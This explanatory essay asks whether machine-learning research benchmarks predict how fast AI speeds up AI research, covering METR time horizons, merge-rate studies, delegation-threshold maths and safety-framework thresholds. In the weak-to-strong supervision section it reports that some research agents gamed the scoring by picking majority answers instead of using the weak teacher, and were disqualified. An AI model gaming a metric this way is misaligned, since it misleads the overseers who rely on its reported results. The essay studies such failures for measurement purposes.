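# Do machine-learning research benchmarks predict faster AI research?

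## What the scores measure and what acceleration means

A machine-learning research benchmark is a set of tasks involved in building AI systems, such as making code run faster on graphics chips or rerunning the experiments in a published paper. Evaluators give the tasks to an agent, an AI model that works through a task by itself, running code and using tools over many steps, and they grade the results. The agent's autonomous score is the share of tasks it completes without human help, or its graded result on them. These scores have risen fast since 2024, and people often read them as a sign of how much AI speeds up AI research, which the benchmarks don't measure.

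It is an open question whether that reading is sound. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI company staff, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. They could not agree on whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or level off. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop report, concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast the trend. One problem is the tests themselves, and another is that people use the word "acceleration" for at least four different quantities.

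### The tests

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing AI agents with human researchers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed it. It sets seven open-ended research-engineering problems. For each one, the agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end graphics chips and a way to score its progress. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts under the same conditions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

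MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It compares each entry with the human leaderboard and awards it a gold, silver or bronze medal, or none. At release, the best agent earned at least a bronze in about 17% of the competitions.

PaperBench and CORE-Bench both use published papers, but PaperBench requires much more work. In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, the agent gets the text of a machine-learning paper and has to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. A second AI model grades the attempt against a long rubric. The best agent scored about 21% when PaperBench was released in 2025. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the original code and data, has to make them run, and answers questions about the output. One of the benchmark's creators declared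 it solved in December 2025. The launch scores for MLE-bench and PaperBench come from 2024 models, so they don't measure what current models can do. Newer benchmark work covers a wider range of research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) concerns open scientific research problems, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) concerns reproducing science across disciplines.

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put weak and strong models on one scale. METR pays programmers to do a range of tasks and times them, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

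$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter (a quarter of $h$ when $\beta = 1$). Horizons measure task difficulty in human working time, not how long a model can work unattended. The model may take far less time than the human, or more.

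Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because a model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate the upper end of the curve. METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a human eight hours or longer, but this was still too few. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could move the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", so for stronger models a horizon on these tasks is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement.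 Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and people with jobs might not agree to do it.

In all of these tests, someone has already decided what the task is and how to recognise success. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. These problems are common in research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out generating and ranking research ideas. They propose other metrics to use alongside the scores.

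### Four quantities called acceleration

When someone says that AI makes a laboratory three times faster, they could mean any of these:

- Task speed-up: the time a task takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Value uplift: the factor by which AI raises the worth of what a person produces, after they have changed which tasks they do.
- Researcher uplift: the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output, with compute (the chips available for experiments) held fixed.
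- Overall research speed-up: the factor by which AI raises a laboratory's rate of AI progress, which depends on compute as well as on researchers.

A hypothetical team shows how much benchmark scores and research acceleration can differ. Its researchers are identical, and each works 160 hours a month. Before AI, each spends 80 hours coding eight experiments, at ten hours per experiment, and 80 hours deciding what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. Each researcher's monthly output is worth 100 points: 5 for each experiment and 60 for everything else.

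Now suppose an agent cuts the coding for an experiment from ten hours to two, a task speed-up of 5. The original eight experiments take 16 hours, which frees 64, and each researcher uses those hours to run 32 more experiments. Nobody ran these before because they weren't worth ten hours each, and they add only 2.5 points apiece. Output rises by 80 points to 180, a value uplift of 1.8.

However, the team ran half of the 32 extra experiments on chips borrowed from its neighbours. If each researcher had only the old allotment of chips, those 16 experiments would not run, and the researchers would spend the hours waiting. Output would then be 140, and researcher uplift would be 1.4. If the whole laboratory consisted of such teams, and its progress with a fixed stock of chips grew as the square root of researcher output, the overall research speed-up would be √1.4, or about 1.2. Progress would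 grow more slowly than output because the big training runs that turn ideas into a better model would still take as long as before.

So a researcher on this team can truthfully report that AI made her coding five times faster in a month when her laboratory moved 20% faster. The four numbers need not fall in this order. An agent that lets a researcher do something she couldn't do before raises value uplift, but no speedup can be calculated for that task because there is no earlier time to compare.

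METR found a gap of this kind at Anthropic in 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The productivity estimate is much less reliable because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the faster rise in capabilities to AI. Even so, the two figures differ by a factor of about six, so using one in place of the other would be a large error.

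### Ranking models and sizing a gain

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. For research benchmarks, that outcome is research speed-up. A claim that benchmarks predict speed-up means little unless it specifies which of the four quantities it concerns.

A benchmark can rank models correctly by usefulness without predicting how large the gain from each will be. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 40% and 60% on a benchmark. They might give a researcher an uplift of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.1, or of 1.1, 2 and 10. The rank correlation between score and uplift is 1 in both cases, so the ranking can't distinguish them. A correct ranking is also easy to get, because if each new model is more useful than the last, almost any test on which new models beat old ones will rank them by usefulness.

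Ranking may be enough for a team choosing between two models. Using scores to show that a laboratory has doubled its pace requires a curve that relates score to gain in research speed, fitted to cases where someone measured both. The curve also has to hold for models stronger than those used to fit it. Saturation undermines both uses, because once scores are near the maximum, the next real improvement barely changes them.

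Wijk and colleagues draw a narrower inference from RE-Bench. They reason that if agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, the agents probably can't automate the experts' work. This seems right to the extent that the tasks are easier than the job, and Wijk and colleagues say the tasks are smaller in scope than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. But because the tasks are easier, a high score is weaker evidence that agents can automate the job. It removes one reason to think that automation is far off, but doesn't measure how much faster AI research would go.

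### The thresholds that depend on it

Toner and colleagues warn that automating AI research could leave people with less understanding and control of the process, and less time to react to its results. The large AI companies have written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required for different capabilities.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs (within a factor of five). The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automation. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress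 in aggregate AI capabilities. The baselines are the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, rather than headcount, compute or general productivity, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

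In the policy's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs need not double the rate. Anthropic (2026) had clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the older wording allowed both interpretations. The threshold is therefore a twofold speed-up in research overall, and the invented team above is far below it despite its fivefold speed-up on tasks.

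OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable assistant, with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, would have helped each of them in 2024. That is close to a researcher uplift, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on it. A model is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. The leading indicator of this is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. This is an overall research speed-up of 5. Either indicator is enough to make a model Critical. The framework requires stronger security controls at High, and at Critical it requires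 OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no criterion for "superhuman" here, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

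None of these thresholds mentions a benchmark score, yet scores are most of what outsiders see. METR had unusual access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Scores can be used both to observe acceleration and to forecast it, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Anthropic's capability index summarizes benchmark results, and its rate of increase is one way to observe the doubling that the policy describes, though only after the research behind it has happened. Using a single model's score on a research benchmark to infer how that model will change next year's pace of research is a forecast, and it requires the demanding kind of predictive validity.

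Anthropic's own judgement has changed quickly. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its August risk report put the acceleration below twofold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that later that month the company said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Estimates of acceleration now affect decisions like this, so an overestimate can cause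 needless delay and an underestimate can mean that safeguards arrive late.

### From a score to a faster laboratory

For a higher benchmark score to mean a faster laboratory, several things have to be true together, and the size of the gain can change at each of them:

1. Work that satisfies the test's grader also satisfies the people who have to build on it.
2. On the tasks that come up in the laboratory, the agent clears the delegation threshold, the success rate above which handing over a task saves time once one counts briefing, checking and failures.
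3. Researchers do hand the work over, which requires that the agent fit their code, their tools and their habits.
4. The tasks that got faster used to fill a good part of the week, and the hours they free go to something of value.
5. The extra output does not pile up behind scarce compute or scarce judgement. How far it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input, such as code, makes up for less of another.

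## From a passing score to work that can be used

An automatic grader checks what a program can check easily, such as whether the tests pass or whether a model's error rate has fallen. A colleague who has to build on the work also needs readable code, documentation, sound reasoning, and a result that holds on data the agent never saw. Benchmarks mostly leave these out because a person would have to check them by hand for every attempt by every model.

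A passing attempt that nobody can use saves a laboratory little or no time. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having both the grader and people who know the work judge the same outputs.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's randomised trial of AI assistance, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks alone and without seeing the tests.

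It passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (give or take 19 points). METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none, including the four that had passed, could be merged into the project without substantial extra work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had an error in its core logic that the tests missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. Across all 15 solutions, the estimated average was 42 minutes. These estimates are rough, since the reviewers had not written the original code.

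These tasks were not unusually hard by the benchmark's own standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour, so a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. The difference was in the standard for success. Faults in documentation and formatting were also about as common in solutions that passed as in those that failed, so passing did not indicate whether a solution had them.

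Even with this result, the agent may sometimes write mergeable code. If one solution in ten were ready to merge, a sample of 15 would contain none about a fifth of the time. Both projects are also strict about documentation and style, which a researcher can do without in a script that will only be run twice.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a much larger follow-up. Four maintainers of three projects, who decide what gets merged, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. Five models wrote the patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They were also told to overlook missing tests, and this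 instruction helped the agents.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided AI merge rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, merge rates were 24 points below test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Style was a common reason, but some patches broke other code and some did not fix the issue.

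METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) to check one particular solution, so the tests may fail a different solution that works. In METR's small check of failed patches from 27 issues, this had happened on only one issue. On this benchmark, the tests seem to have wrongly passed far more patches than they wrongly failed.

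These figures are enough to convert a pass rate into a rate of usable work:

$$u = \frac{p \times a}{b}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks on which the agent passes the tests, $a$ is the share of its passing solutions that reviewers accept, and $b$ is the share of good human work that the same reviewers accept. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100 and reviewers accept 24 of those 60 solutions. If $a$ is therefore 0.4 and $b$ is 0.68, $u$ is 0.60 × 0.4 / 0.68, or about 0.35. The benchmark score would be 60%, but a team could use the agent's work without changes on about 35% of the tasks. Some of the rest may be worth repairing, depending on how long it takes to check.

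### Research results

Software at least comes with tests. In research, automatic grading works best when the whole project amounts to raising one number, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project of this kind. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: using a weak AI model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

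$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

where $w$ is the weak model's performance, $c$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and $s$ is its performance after training by the weak model. A score of 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum.

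Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system it uses for its products, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. That was one trial of one method with simple scoring, so it isn't strong evidence that such methods fail on large models. But Anthropic thinks the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given. Some agents also exploited the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer instead of using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

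The improvement from 23% to 97% on the metric produced no detectable gain on the kind of model that a laboratory sells. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a more successful later project, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This project targeted a large model from the start, but its result is still a score on chosen tests.

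Many research questions have no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has shifted away from the kind of data a model was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips. At least one of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

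The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result in their papers. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mostly through poor judgement. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on data shift tried several signals that failed, then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent went back to look for a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget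 unspent.

AI reviewers also read the drafts, so their judgements can be compared with those of the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults the human reviewers later thought most damaging. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the stricter tools recognise quality or reject everything.

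A much larger comparison, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), shows the danger of relying on automated reviewers. Its reviewer gave papers by Anthropic's Claude Code agent an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. But these scores can't show that the agent's papers are good enough to accept, because the reviewer barely separated accepted human papers (5.59 on average) from rejected ones (5.34). That difference is much smaller than the usual spread among Claude Code's own papers (a standard deviation of 0.70).

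Outsiders often lack the material to check the results of automated research systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues has obvious limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The team reran the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Most of the same faults appeared, so the first agent software probably didn't cause them.

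The bigger uncertainty is how much these failures matter for the pace of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, an agent that can't write a NeurIPS paper might still do much of the work that makes models better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Their result is good evidence against giving agents whole projects in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about giving them parts of projects.

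### Messier tasks

A lot of ordinary work with unclear goals or slow feedback falls between a tidy programming task and an open research question. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such messiness matters. They rated the tasks that take a person a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

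Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. He argues that there is a strong case for making this the headline result, because METR accepts that messiness captures some of what separates its tasks from real work. He says that this result would have had far less impact than the well-known graph of rising time horizons if METR had published it instead.

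METR had already responded to this in the paper. Kwa and colleagues found that performance had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR and Witkin are mostly answering different questions. Predicting when agents will reach a given level requires the trend, and lower performance on messy tasks only makes that date later. Witkin has the better case on how much work an agent can take over today, which depends on its current level of performance. Estimating research speed-up at a particular moment also requires knowing the level at that moment.

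His figure has problems as a discount, though. It comes from models released up to early 2025, and it doesn't adjust for task length, so some of the poor performance may arise because the messier tasks take longer. It may also overstate what the agents can do, because every task in the suite, even the messy ones, has an automatic grader, so the figure doesn't include the gap between passing and being usable.

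### Is the discount constant?

If usable work were always the same fraction of benchmark success, the trend in scores would still be informative, because a constant discount on time horizons amounts to a fixed delay. METR applied the time-horizon method to its merge data and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, roughly a sevenfold overstatement. That gap is about 2.8 doublings, so at Anthropic's figure of roughly four months per doubling, usable work would run about 11 months behind the benchmark.

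A discount that grows is much more serious than a fixed one. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the horizon delays the arrival of one-month tasks by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Witkin thinks there may be a growing discount like this in the human timings. Engineers who know the code might finish long tasks much faster than METR's paid testers did, while very short tasks can't get much shorter. Correcting for that would make the horizon's growth slower. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on a small set of METR's internal tasks, which gives some support to the claim about engineers who know the code. It doesn't show how the error varies with task length.

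The merge data are the most direct evidence on whether the discount changes, and they are noisy. These are the horizons for all five models:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
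| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratio ranges from 2 to nearly 20, so it doesn't look constant. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests but does worse with the maintainers, mainly because its code quality was poor. But many of these horizons lie outside the range of task lengths that the benchmark covers well, and METR warns against reading a trend into them. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than merge rates (standard error 5.5). That difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the sample includes only models that led the field at release, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

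Training could widen or narrow the gap between passing tests and producing usable work. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that an automatic grader scores highly, which improves whatever the grader checks but may improve other qualities less. METR notes that AI judges might come to reward readability and documentation as well, in which case training would improve those too. Test performance and code quality can improve unevenly. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than its predecessor but got few additional patches accepted, because many that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.

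The same rise in score can mean very different gains in usable work, depending on how many passing solutions reviewers accept. In the worked example, suppose a new agent passes 90 tasks out of 100 instead of 60, and usable work is measured relative to the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. If reviewers still accept 40% of the agent's passing solutions, usable work rises by half, from 35% to 53%, as the score does. If they accept 30%, it rises only slightly, to 40%. If they accept 68%, it rises to 90%, more than two and a half times the old level.

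The gap between passing tests and producing usable code is probably smaller for models newer than those METR tested. Many Anthropic staff believe Claude's code was worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though not all of them agree, and they are judging their own product. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged those sessions, so this evidence has the same weakness as a benchmark score.

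Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids part of the problem by counting only changes that a project has merged. It examined 7,524 merged pull requests to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's output for a day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, and reviewers' standards may have changed as agents wrote more of the code. Still, the results suggest that large amounts of AI-assisted code now pass review. If a growing share of the code that passes tests is also usable, benchmark scores understate the recent growth in usable work, especially on tests where models already score close to the maximum.

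For open-ended research, there isn't yet a trend to assess, because Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single generation. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models on a larger set of papers.

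## How reliable an agent must be before delegation saves time

Even when an agent can produce usable work, delegating a task to it saves time only if its success rate is above a certain level, called the delegation threshold. This threshold depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work, and on how much time a failure wastes.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a person needs $T$ hours to do a task alone. Briefing the agent and checking its work take $c$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, she does the whole task herself. Her expected time is

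$$c + (1 - p)T$$

Delegation saves time when this is less than $T$, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

If a task takes a person four hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes one, delegation saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. The task speed-up is the four hours divided by the expected time with delegation, so it is 1.33 if the agent succeeds half the time, 2.2 at 80% and 3.8 at 99%. It can't exceed 4, because the person spends an hour on briefing and checking even if the agent is perfect. These figures count only the person's hours, assuming she does something else while the agent runs.

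An agent can therefore be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. The speed-up also grows faster as reliability increases. In this example, the last 20 percentage points of reliability add more to the speed-up than the first 80, so a nearly saturated benchmark may not show most of the remaining gain.

The time spent checking an agent's work matters as much as its success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on two kinds of four-hour task, so its benchmark score is the same for both. For the first kind, a program does most of the checking and the person spends 12 minutes in all, so the speed-up is 4. For the second, the person has to reread the code and rerun the analysis, which takes three hours including the briefing. The success rate needed to save time rises to 75%, and the speed-up falls to 1.05.

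Most benchmark tasks have results that are quick to check, while research also produces results that are slow to check. A computer can quickly test whether new code runs faster on a chip, but checking an explanation of why a training method works can take days. Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a research claim, with formal proof checkers at the top, tests that a computer can run a little below them, and human judgement and AI models' opinions near the bottom. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of the agents that attempted their NeurIPS questions. They wanted to understand the failures, which takes longer than rejecting a paper, but a laboratory that wanted to build on such work would also need to look beyond the write-up.

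The formula often overstates the time lost to a failure, because a failed attempt can be a useful start. If the person can repair any failure in two hours instead of starting again, she spends at most three hours on the four-hour task, and delegation saves time at any success rate. METR's reviewers estimated 42 minutes of repair for tasks that had taken 1.3 hours, which is some evidence that repairing a failed attempt at a software task is often faster than starting again.

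She can also ask the agent to try again. If attempts are independent and each takes another $c$ hours of her time, her expected time until one succeeds is $c/p$. The threshold is still $c/T$, but at a 50% success rate the speed-up is 2 instead of 1.33.

Whether retrying works depends on how consistent the agent is, which an average score doesn't measure. Two agents can both succeed on 80% of attempts even if the first always solves the same four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. A researcher who has learned what the first agent can't do keeps those tasks for herself and gets a speed-up of 2.5. She can't predict which tasks the second agent will fail, but she gets a speed-up of 3.2 by retrying after failures. Retrying a failed task with the first agent would lose her an hour each time, because it would fail again.

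### Errors that get past the check

So far the person has caught every failure. Let $m$ be the share of failures she misses, and let $D$ be the hours that each missed failure eventually costs, including the time to redo the task. The expected time becomes

$$c + (1 - p)\big[(1 - m)T + mD\big]$$

and delegation pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{T - c}{(1 - m)T + mD}$$

Suppose she misses one failure in ten on the same four-hour task. The table gives the threshold and the speed-up for two values of $D$. A speed-up below 1 means delegation makes her slower.

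| | No missed failures | Each missed failure costs 40 hours | Each missed failure costs 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation threshold | 25% | 61% | 85% |
| Speed-up at 50% success | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Speed-up at 80% success | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Speed-up at 99% success | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

A researcher who spends a week following up a wrong result loses forty hours, and four researchers who do so lose 160. Research is especially exposed to this because people use its results to decide what to do next. Users tend to report a bug in a product, but a false negative result can end a line of work, and then nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. The agent that wrongly concluded that no signal could detect data shift made this kind of error, and a team that believed it would have dropped a question that human researchers had answered.

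More checking helps only a little. Suppose a missed error wastes 160 hours, and a second hour of checking halves the number of errors the researcher misses. The reliability the agent needs for delegation to save time then falls from 85% to 83%, and the speed-up can no longer exceed a factor of 2. She saves more time if the agent makes fewer mistakes, or makes them where a program can catch them.

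People working without AI also make mistakes that nobody catches, so strictly the calculation should include only the agent's extra errors. The values for $m$ and $D$ are invented, but the problem does occur at OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments there that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

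### How success falls with length

Long tasks usually consist of steps that depend on each other. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing ten steps correctly is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. On a four-hour task that needs one hour of briefing and checking, that success rate speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.1.

The person can do better by checking each step as the agent finishes it, but only if the checks are quick. Suppose each of the ten steps would take her 24 minutes, and she redoes any step that fails. If a check takes six minutes, her expected total is 1.4 hours, a speed-up of 2.9. If it takes 18 minutes, the total is 3.4 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.2.

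The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the idea of dependent steps into a general formula. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. If $h$ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon then works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

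Humans already looked like an exception to the constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, though combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

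Gus Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale of task lengths the agent can handle, and $\kappa$ sets how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. When $\kappa = 1$, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with about 0.37 for humans. These findings persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he put $\kappa$ at about 0.6 for the typical agent.

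Hamilton also separates two kinds of improvement that a single success rate combines. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but he found no clear relation between a model's capability and its $\kappa$. If that holds, agents can now do longer tasks but still lack the human pattern, in which someone who gets past the first few minutes rarely fails later. He warns against reading much into this, because he estimated two correlated parameters from limited data, and the weak early models failed almost immediately.

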